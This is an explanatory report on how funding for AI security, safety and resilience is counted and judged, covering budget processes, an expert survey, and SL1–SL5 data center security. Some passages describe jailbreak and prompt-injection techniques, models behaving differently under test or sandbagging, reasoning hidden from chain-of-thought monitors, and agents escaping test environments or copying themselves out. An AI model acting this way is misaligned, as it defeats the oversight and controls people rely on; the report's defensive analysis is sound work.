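# Public Investment in Protecting AI Systems and How Funding Gaps Are Assessed

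## What is being protected, and what is a funding gap?

Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations pay for measures that make artificial intelligence (AI) harder to attack, less likely to hurt people, or less damaging when it fails. These measures range from guards at a data center to tests of whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon. Some analysts argue that the world spends too little on them, a shortfall they call a funding gap. Whether there is a gap, and how big it is, depends on what counts as protection, which kinds of money are included in the total, and what standard is used to judge whether the total is enough.

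### The parts of an AI system

An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, developers gather data, train the model in two stages, build it into a product, release it, and then keep monitoring and updating it. Money for protection can go to any of these steps.

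Protection starts with the training data, an immense number of examples that developers collect from across the internet, then filter and standardize. An attacker can change what the model learns by slipping examples into the data, which is called data poisoning. Developers can also cause harm through carelessness, for instance by leaving in private records that the model later repeats.

The next assets to protect are the code and the know-how for improving a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, identifies 44 routes an attacker could use to get this know-how. Some of the know-how fits into a few lines of code or a brief conversation.

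Training turns data and code into model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief avoids nearly all of that cost. In a 2024 study of how to protect weights, RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organization and warned that a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. This is because the filters and monitoring that a company puts around its model stay with the company.

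The weights are stored on chips in data centers. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, all of which need power, cooling and network connections. A saboteur could attack any of these, and a fire or a failed pump can do the same harm by accident. RAND grades protection against theft by security level, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states.

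Staff have access to all of this, and they carry part of the know-how in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that computer defenses alone cannot protect it.

The public uses the end product, a deployed service in which developers combine one or more models with a chat interface, content filters and often web access. An attacker can misuse the service without breaking into it, by writing prompts that get past the filters, which is called jailbreaking. Some services also work as agents, which take actions on a computer to pursue a goal. An agent can do damage by mistake, even without an attacker.

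*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, similarly sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. But attention tends to settle on one part of a system at a time. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) describes a shift in focus from training data around 2017 to model weights today, and warns that policy made this way becomes lopsided. Budgets can become lopsided too, if a country spends heavily on guarding weights but leaves training data unprotected.

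### Three aims that budgets mix

AI security protects AI systems, and the computers and people behind them, against theft, sabotage and tampering, for example by locking server rooms. AI safety is work to keep an AI system from causing harm, whether through misuse or through its own behavior. This includes testing whether a model gives out bomb recipes. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm that AI causes or enables. Bengio and colleagues list resilience measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, to stop people from buying the makings of a dangerous virus, and keeping offline backups so that an organization can rebuild after a cyberattack.

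*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives an economic reason for caring about the last of these. A country's long-run benefit from AI is its gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that recovers quickly keeps more of the gains, even if a rival built the better system first.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security (2025)* notes that many people use the two terms interchangeably, and that a security breach can cause a safety failure or the reverse. For example, someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reports that some experts take safety to mean reliability, as when a self-driving car stops at a red light, while others include deepfakes, bias and jailbreaking. Jailbreaking is hard to classify because it is an attack on the system but usually harms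 someone else.

AI agents make it even harder to separate security spending from safety spending. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, on what they call control incidents. The guidance defines these as cases in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's controls, although neither the operator nor an adversary told it to. The threat comes from the system that the controls are meant to constrain, so money for better containment is both security and safety spending. An analyst who adds the two budgets together may count it twice.

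Spending on AI to defend ordinary computers is often described by the same name. NIST's draft cybersecurity guidelines of December 2025 treat securing AI systems, defending networks with AI, and thwarting attacks that use AI as separate though overlapping concerns. Political documents draw these distinctions less carefully. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on an executive order of June 2026, groups AI innovation with the cyber defense of military and civilian government networks. Spending on those networks could do a lot of good without making any AI model harder to steal.

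### One program, several totals

An invented program shows how much this matters. Suppose a government announces a $200 million "AI security program" with these lines:

| Budget line | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the model weights and data center of a government laboratory | $30 million | Security |
| Research on stopping jailbreaks | $20 million | Security or safety |
| Evaluations of how AI models behave | $20 million | Safety |
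| DNA order screening and offline backups for hospitals | $40 million | Resilience |
| AI tools that look for intruders on ordinary government networks | $90 million | General cyber defense |

An analyst who counts only the protection of AI systems against theft and sabotage gets a total of $30 million. Counting jailbreak research as security raises it to $50 million. Security and safety together come to $70 million, and adding resilience brings the total to $110 million. The figure in the minister's press release is $200 million. All of these totals are added correctly, yet the largest is almost seven times the smallest. The classification of the remaining $90 million is also open to argument, because some of the intruders will use AI themselves, so part of that money could be counted as resilience.

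Labels also change over time, so someone who searches budget documents for "AI" could easily mistake a change of name for a funding cut. Since Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, US agencies have been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. NASA is updating its communications to match, according to Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a page the agency revised in November 2026. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* now describes the foundation as a major federal funder of "SI research". Earlier budgets list the federal body that tests advanced AI models as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, but it appears as CAISSI in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

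### What the money buys, and when it becomes real

Two programs with the same aim and budget can buy quite different things. Suppose $24 million of the laboratory's $30 million pays for a new building and $6 million pays for guards, monitoring and background checks. The next year, the building already exists, so the budget falls to $6 million with no loss of protection. Construction spending is large and occasional. Running costs recur, and protection weakens when they are no longer paid. Research produces knowledge that may not lead to a working defense, but if it does, many organizations can use it.

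Government oversight capacity, which includes CAISI, is a separate category. It consists of the people and equipment officials use to test models, write standards and check what companies tell them. It protects nothing directly, but without it a government has little way to know whether anyone else's protection works.

At the two highest levels of protection for know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A budget would include the facilities and vetting but not the slower research, which a company may well mind more. Some of the measures could also take years to prepare, so a large sum granted in one year would not put them in place that year.

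Public money also passes through several stages, and a headline may quote a figure from any of them. In the United States, the yearly cycle begins with the President's request, which is due on the first Monday in February, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process* explains. The request is not binding, and Congress then works with two types of law, which a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) guide distinguishes. An authorization act creates or continues a program. It can fund some programs directly, but for those that depend on yearly funding it may only name a sum that is "authorized to be appropriated", and a later appropriation act must provide the money.

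An appropriation lets an agency take on obligations, which are binding commitments, such as signed contracts, that the Treasury must honor. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* calls the eventual payments outlays. Agencies often have to commit the money within one or several years, and whatever they have not committed by then lapses. Congress can also cancel unused money earlier. If Congress fails to pass its regular bills by October 1, the start of the fiscal year, it can pass a temporary measure, which typically continues the previous year's amounts. A new AI office that had no funding the previous year may therefore receive none under such a measure.

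The invented program might have a request of $200 million, an authorization of $250 million and an appropriation of $120 million. By the end of the fiscal year, the agency might have committed $100 million of that appropriation and paid out $60 million. If the appropriation was good for one year only, the agency can no longer commit the remaining $20 million. A newspaper could report any of these figures as what the government "is spending".

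Private pledges need the same care. Bengio and colleagues mention Stargate, OpenAI's project to build AI infrastructure, which has pledges of $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year if the money arrives and is spread evenly. They also mention $25 billion pledged by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Technical work on resilience is only one of the causes that pledge covers, so counting the whole sum as funding for protection would be an overestimate.

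Companies also give support in kind. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an effort to find flaws in widely used software before attackers do, came with up to $100 million in credits for using one of the company's AI models and $4 million in cash donations. Anthropic later priced the model at $125 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, plus a lower charge for input, so $100 million would cover at most 800 billion tokens of output. The credits are useful to someone with a lot of code to check, but they cannot pay a programmer to repair the flaws the model finds. Unused credits cost Anthropic nothing, and supplying the used ones probably costs it less than the list price. Adding the two sums into "$104 million for security" obscures these differences between credits and cash, as well as the project's aim, which is mostly to make other people's software more resilient.

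### What makes a shortfall a gap

In US budgeting, a "funding gap" usually means a period in which an agency has no appropriation in force, and the Congressional Research Service lists such gaps alongside government shutdowns. In debates about AI, the phrase means the difference between what someone spends and what they ought to spend by a stated standard, so a low spending figure alone does not establish a gap.

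Analysts use three main yardsticks to assess a funding gap. The first is the cost of a task. They add up what the necessary staff, equipment and buildings cost and compare the total with the task's budget. The second is another budget, such as spending on building AI or what an older industry spends to guard against its own dangers. The third is expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. By this measure, more spending is justified as long as an extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss.

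An assessment of a funding gap depends as much on the choice of spending figure as on the yardstick. If the invented program's task costs $150 million, there appears to be a surplus of $100 million using the authorization and a gap of $30 million using the appropriation. Estimating the task's cost also requires deciding whom to keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would probably take to protect particular know-how against a given class of attacker, and leave organizations to decide what is worth protecting.

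Bengio and colleagues claim there is a funding gap for resilience. They call known investments limited relative to the potential scale of the risks, and small compared with overall AI investment, citing the $33.9 billion of private money that went into generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) in 2024 and the Stargate pledges. The claim may be right, but these figures don't establish it. The $33.9 billion was invested in a single year, while the Stargate money is a promise spread over four years. The "potential scale" of a risk also leaves out its probability, which their definition of risk includes. They also report little evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks, so nobody can yet say with much confidence how much harm another million dollars would prevent.

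A large ratio of AI spending to security spending does not by itself show a funding gap. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data center and $10 million on guarding it, a ratio of 100 to 1. It then spends another $1 billion on better chips for the same building. The ratio doubles, but the fence is the same length and needs about as many guards. However, model weights that took twice the investment to produce are more valuable to steal, so a thief might try harder to get them, and the existing security would then no longer be enough. The ratio doesn't show whether this has happened. A high ratio is a fair reason to investigate, especially since developers bear only part of the harm if things go wrong, but that means examining the security itself and the likely attackers.

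## Which protective measures are named most often?

Testing AI models is the protective measure that governments and researchers recommend most often. Seven of eight prominent documents from 2025 and 2026 name it, and six call for a way to report incidents or share news of them. Only two mention filters and other safeguards that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests.

### Eight documents and what they name

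Two of the eight sources are catalogues. Bengio and colleagues describe measures without recommending any policy. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked researchers to rate a long list of research areas.

Three more are policy papers. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes federal research priorities. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is about how the US government could prepare for dangerous AI without heavy regulation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, covers what to do if people can no longer restrain an AI system.

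The last three documents are official. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) assigns tasks to agencies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in how Britain handles AI. Twelve days later, the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which calls on nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. The British government's proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact, would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

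All eight documents deal with advanced AI in general and name concrete measures, but the selection is narrow. Every document is in English, most are American or British, and none comes from an AI company, the European Union or China. In the table, "yes" means a document recommends a measure or, in the two catalogues, lists it. For the CNAS, RAND and parliamentary reports, only headline recommendations and chapter headings count.

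| Document | Tests | Misuse filters | Safety research | Monitoring | Incident sharing | Standards, audits | Resilience | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| United States federal government | yes | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| O'Brien and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | | yes | | yes |
| Kraprayoon | yes | | yes | yes | | | | yes |
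| CNAS | yes | | | | yes | | yes | |
| Somani and colleagues | yes | | yes | yes | yes | | yes | yes |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | yes | | | | yes | yes | | |
| Prime Minister's Office | | | | | yes | yes | | |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. The Compact's "independent safety checks" count as audits here, but they would probably involve tests too, in which case every source would name testing. Monitoring reaches five sources only if the term is read generously, since Kraprayoon mostly means watching for intruders, and Somani and colleagues treat monitoring as an existing method that needs improvement.

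The documents also influenced one another. Kraprayoon co-wrote the IAPS survey, and CNAS builds openly on the Action Plan. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, writes in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the Prime Minister picked up many of the committee's principles. If each of these pairs counts as one source, five sources remain. Testing appears in all five and misuse filters in two, but incident sharing drops into a tie with research, monitoring, audits and security, at four each. The count therefore supports ranking testing first and misuse filters last, but gives little support for ranking the measures in between.

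A measure's presence on these lists also doesn't show how much money it deserves. For example, the committee's ten gaps include a power to stop dangerous AI, liability for harm and a legal right of access to models. These measures may cost a government little beyond the staff to use them, and they shift much of the expense to companies.

### The IAPS survey

O'Brien and colleagues asked where money would do the most good. With advice from about 15 experts, they listed 105 technical research areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers to respond, many of whom had been first author on key papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so, about one in ten. Of the 43 who gave details about themselves, roughly half worked at universities and only one worked mainly for a government.

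Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area within them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying an area's two average ratings gives a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. The researchers dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either statement, leaving 76.

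| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting what new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
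| 5 | Tests of cyberattack skills | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 31 | Security of model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 |
| 34 | Data center security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 14.20 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 51 | Defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterization | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
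| 75 | Implicit bias of optimization algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The bottom three are mathematical questions about why training works at all. Practical testing and monitoring dominate the top.

The exact ranks are not very reliable. The 105 areas received about five assessments each on average, and the top area's perfect importance score came from three people. If one of them had answered "neutral", the area would have fallen to sixth. Whole categories, including privacy and fairness, dropped out because too few people rated them. Respondents were also rating their own fields, which people seldom consider a poor use of $10 million. This makes it less impressive that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, a result O'Brien and colleagues consider a strong signal for funders.

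They also conclude that tests for dangerous capabilities are "undercapitalized", but the survey is weak evidence for that. Only five of the 31 respondents who favored such work wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of money for top talent, and respondents weren't asked how much anyone was already spending.

### Where frequent mention and expert priority part ways

The documents and the experts agree on testing and diverge most on security. Access control, which governs who and what can reach a model, ties for the third-highest importance score of all 76 areas, yet it ranks 44th overall because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Supply chain security ranks 41st for the same reason. A low promise score can therefore mean that a problem needs far more than $10 million, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programs lasting two to five years for this kind of work.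 Respondents also disagreed more about data center security than about almost any other area.

Incident sharing came second in the tally but has no rank in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues left out policy and governance, as well as measures far removed from the model itself, so respondents could not rank a reporting system or a hospital's backups above more model tests.

The experts gave high priority to interactions among many AI agents, ranking every area in that category in the top 30. Kraprayoon also makes agents one of three priorities, but the main recommendations in the official documents include little on the subject.

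Misuse filters rank low on both lists, possibly because companies already have a motive to pay for them. Kraprayoon argues that customers and liability push companies to fix visible failures, and that public money should go to problems the market neglects.

### Evaluations and red-teaming

In an evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks and score the results. For example, to learn whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, they might ask it about the laboratory steps where beginners get stuck. Red-teaming is less scripted, with people or automated systems playing the attacker and adapting to what the model does. Funding for this work pays for specialists and computing time. Outside testers also need access to the model, which companies do not always give.

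A test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, as companies sometimes do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A test that finds no problems is harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 requests. A team that tries 1,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answers, but a public service that handles 10 million requests a day would give 1,000 of them daily. More testing makes rare failures easier to catch, but it helps less when models can tell a test from real use and behave differently during the test, which Bengio and colleagues consider increasingly common. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

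Testing can also create risks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AI agents have recently broken out of test environments, so evaluation budgets now have to cover containment too.

### Filters against misuse

Companies usually put several barriers between a user and a harmful answer. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A separate program, often a smaller AI model, screens what the user types, and another screens the reply. Some companies also check who their customers are before giving them access to riskier abilities. These barriers are mainly meant to stop people who want help with a crime, but the filters also catch harmful replies that nobody asked for. Companies pay to develop these measures, and the filters also use computing power on every request, so the cost grows with the number of users.

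Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but determined attackers still get through. They put a request into code, translate it into a language that was rare in the training data, or split it into innocent-looking questions spread over several conversations. One project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from members of the public. Developers also publish results for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of these attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time but remained relatively high.

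Layering protective measures helps most when the layers fail for different reasons. If three barriers each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. If the same attacks get past all three, the figure is still one in ten. Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's odds. An attacker with a 1 percent chance per attempt has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

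None of these measures works well for open-weight models, because anyone can download the models and retrain them to undo the safeguards. A better defense for these models is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defenses added later. This approach seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors, and it may also remove useful abilities.

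### Research on robustness and interpretability

Robustness researchers try to make models behave well under attack. The standard method is adversarial training, in which developers build attacks, see which ones succeed, and train the model to handle them. Almost every leading developer uses it. But developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers keep finding new weaknesses.

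Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model. A model's weights are numbers, and nobody can read its intentions from them the way a programmer reads code. One of the main weaknesses of evaluations is that a model may behave well only because it is being observed. If researchers could identify the internal patterns that accompany deception, they could catch such a model. The US government wants DARPA, its military research agency, to lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness, partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake.

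Funding for this research pays for researchers' time and computing power, but may not produce a usable result. In one proof of concept, tools for analyzing a model's internals helped evaluators find harmful behavior, and Anthropic began using such analysis in 2025. But Bengio and colleagues found that these methods were uncommon and not known to work as well as other ways of testing. Researchers also hope to prove mathematically that models are safe, but these proofs do not yet scale to large models.

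The IAPS respondents seem to have made a similar distinction. They ranked checking and applying interpretability methods 13th and the close study of individual features and circuits inside models 60th, though they disagreed sharply about the latter.

In *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, Faisal (2026) quotes a letter of November 29, 2026, from the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. They wrote that there are "no known methods" of making a model reliably do what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. In a passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, according to Byrne, they added that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. Safety researchers may therefore have less time than they once expected, although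 they can also use AI to speed up their own work.

### Monitoring deployed models

Monitoring begins once people are using a model. A company's software looks for suspicious patterns in conversations and may suspend an account. The software can also check each action an agent plans to take before the agent carries it out, or pass risky ones to a person. Some monitors read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Monitoring can stop a criminal who got past the filters, or an agent that is about to delete the wrong files.

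Much of the money goes to handling false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 100 million conversations are malicious, and a monitor catches 99 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 innocent conversations. Staff would get about 100,000 alarms, and only roughly one in 1,000 would be real. Unlike a research grant, this expense continues for as long as the service runs.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is currently useful for spotting misleading behavior, according to Bengio and colleagues, but it is fragile. If developers train a model until its reasoning looks harmless to the monitor, they may teach it to hide the reasoning that mattered. Human supervisors often can't keep up with the system's speed and tend to trust it too much. Sandboxing, which means cutting an agent off from the internet or from important files, is more reliable. But it makes the agent less useful and can fail, as the breakouts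 from test environments show.

Agent monitoring is one of the survey's better-supported priorities, with nine ratings and little disagreement. Several respondents wanted more funding for it but worried that it resembles ordinary surveillance, so they suggested supporting systems outside direct government control.

### Incident reporting and information sharing

When an AI system causes harm or nearly does, reporting the incident gives other companies whose systems may have the same flaw a chance to fix it before it causes harm there too. The United States federal government plans an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security threats between critical industries. CNAS wants AI companies to take part as well, since they are likely to understand the flaws best. Such a center needs analysts, secure ways to exchange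 information and someone on duty to respond, so it would cost little compared with a data center.

Getting companies to report failures is difficult because a company that admits one may lose customers or face a lawsuit, while much of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. CNAS finds that voluntary sharing between AI companies and the US government already faces obstacles, and expects it to become less adequate as companies have more to lose by being open. It therefore wants the government to have a plan for compulsory sharing ready. The British committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the ten gaps it identifies. CNAS, the committee and Somani and colleagues also want protection for whistleblowers, who can inform officials when a company does not.

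A report also needs to lead to action. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials could receive a timely warning and still not know whether to act on it. There is little evidence that reporting reduces harm from AI. California and the European Union have introduced reporting rules, but at the end of 2025 Bengio and colleagues considered them too new to assess.

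### Standards and audits

A standard describes adequate protection, and an audit checks whether a company provides it. Together they help outsiders tell a careful company from one that only claims to be careful. The money pays for experts to write and update the standards, and for auditors with the skill and access to examine a company's systems.

Companies currently write most of the rules for themselves. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which make conditional promises. A company might pledge that if a model can help novices make a biological weapon, it will tighten security and monitoring before release. The frameworks define such thresholds differently, and unlike rules in aviation or nuclear power, they rarely give an explicit number for acceptable risk. No standardized external audits check whether companies comply. Bengio and colleagues cite a study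 that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

Paying for more auditors would help only up to a point. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but whether those tests would have revealed a dangerous model is a scientific question, and best practices for safeguards are still unsettled. A detailed standard written too early could lock in a weak method. This is probably less likely in ordinary computer security, where experts have much more experience of what works.

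### Defenses for hospitals, utilities and other likely targets

The remaining measures are meant for the attacks that get past everything else. Bengio and colleagues divide them into measures for resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it, and adapting afterward. A hospital can resist a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login. If intruders get in anyway, dividing the network into sections may keep them away from the machines that patients depend on, and offline backups let staff restore records without paying a ransom. Much of this spending goes to ordinary equipment and technicians, and it also protects against attackers who don't use AI.

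Suppliers screen DNA orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening fails if a buyer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen. The Action Plan would therefore require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that do, and would enforce the rule instead of relying on suppliers' assurances.

Experience with disasters and public health suggests that preparation of this kind reduces damage and speeds recovery, though there is little direct evidence that it does so for AI-related harms. Protecting one organization may also not be enough. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with excellent data backups could be unable to operate without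 electricity.

AI can strengthen these defenses. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and in 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting a flaw that was not publicly known. But AI also helps attackers find flaws, and a flaw stays open until someone installs the fix. That could be a problem for owners of critical infrastructure, many of whom have limited money, as the United States federal government acknowledges.

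## What would it take to secure AI data centers against state attackers?

Protecting an AI data center from the most capable governments would require a specially built site, redesigned chips, a network with no link to the internet, and staff who accept close monitoring. That helps explain why researchers in the IAPS survey doubted that $10 million would achieve much for access control or supply chains. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the total cost, so any figure for the funding gap here involves guesswork.

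### Five levels of attack and defense

Most of the vocabulary in this debate, including the security levels, comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 study of weight theft. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. These include running unauthorized code, misusing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery, and breaking into the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 vectors.

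The experts then estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each method, and the researchers designed a security level to match each class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | The attacker's resources, at most | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Standard security products, access controls, software updates |
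| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, encryption during computing, four layers |
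| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, highly trusted suppliers, eight layers |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" stop the attackers specified for its level, but a system at SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

The attackers' budgets cover a single operation and leave out the tools and access that a state has built up over decades. A state can reuse those tools, so one more theft may cost it little. A company therefore can't conclude that it is safe just because an attack built from scratch would cost more than its model is worth.

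A company also can't make up for neglecting one category of attack by spending more on defenses against another. A company with excellent software security can still have its model weights stolen by a bribed employee or from a second copy it forgot about.

### What the SL5 standard requires

RAND offered its levels as a starting point and left companies to adapt them. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into requirements that a builder could follow. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), contains 43 controls, or security requirements, in ten families. It builds on a NIST catalog of controls that many high-security organizations already use.

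The group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) gave a target of three years or less, so the date may have slipped slightly.

The draft covers the slowest measures first because six months is far too short to build a shielded building or design a chip. Chip makers have to include security features in the design before manufacturing starts, so a buyer who asks late must wait for a later generation of chips. The draft's 43 controls, 14 of which deal with purchasing and suppliers, are therefore only part of SL5. Later drafts will add many controls that companies can introduce faster.

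Thiergart and colleagues' draft also covers sabotage and tampering, whereas RAND's study looked only at theft. They treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the data center as a kind of insider, but leave measures aimed specifically at such models to later drafts.

The proposed requirements for the building are based on US government rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows. Everyone enters through two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Computers also give off faint electromagnetic signals that a well-equipped spy can read from a distance. The racks for the most sensitive machines need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

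Even a perfectly secure building offers little protection if the equipment arrives with a backdoor. Buyers would have to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, X-ray critical parts, and test samples of AI chips before accepting them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* raises the same concern about cables, cooling and power systems, and recommends moving production of key components out of China. But buyers have a limited choice of suppliers, since factories in Taiwan do most of the fabrication and packaging of AI chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving supply chains to the United States would take years.

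The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", each in a single facility, which hold the weights and the systems that need to use them directly. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how fast data can leave, and the cap still works if the other defenses fail. This relies on the weights being much larger than any data that legitimately needs to leave. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is one megabit per second, a thief would need about 185 days to get them out, while researchers could still receive roughly 20,000 words of text every second. At 100 megabits per second, the theft would take less than two days. The draft doesn't set a number, so each company would have to choose a cap that suits its models.

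Encryption usually protects data in storage or in transit. But a computer has to decrypt data to work on it, and an intruder who controls the computer can read it then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The AI chip decrypts data only inside itself, blocks the rest of the machine from accessing its memory, and encrypts results before they leave. Current products don't meet SL5 requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the main processor for part of this protection, and commercial products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks.

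Even trusted staff have limited access to the weights. Only tested, digitally signed code can run in an enclave, so researchers can't run commands there interactively. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

The company sorts employees into five vetting tiers. Everyone fills in a background disclosure modeled on the US government's form, and people in the top two tiers are also interviewed. The company repeats its checks every 13 to 18 months. Only the top tier may enter the protected zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. For one room in use around the clock, the two-person rule requires 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before accounting for holidays and sick leave.

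A company may not be able to achieve two of these defenses alone. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 without government help. They also require companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on the model, but acknowledge that no existing method does this reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

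Attackers who can't steal a model's weights may instead try to steal the know-how used to produce them. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's framework to this threat with the help of 20 experts. Most of their 44 attack vectors come from the RAND study. Six are specific to know-how, including surveillance of offices, leaks by former employees, and coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation.

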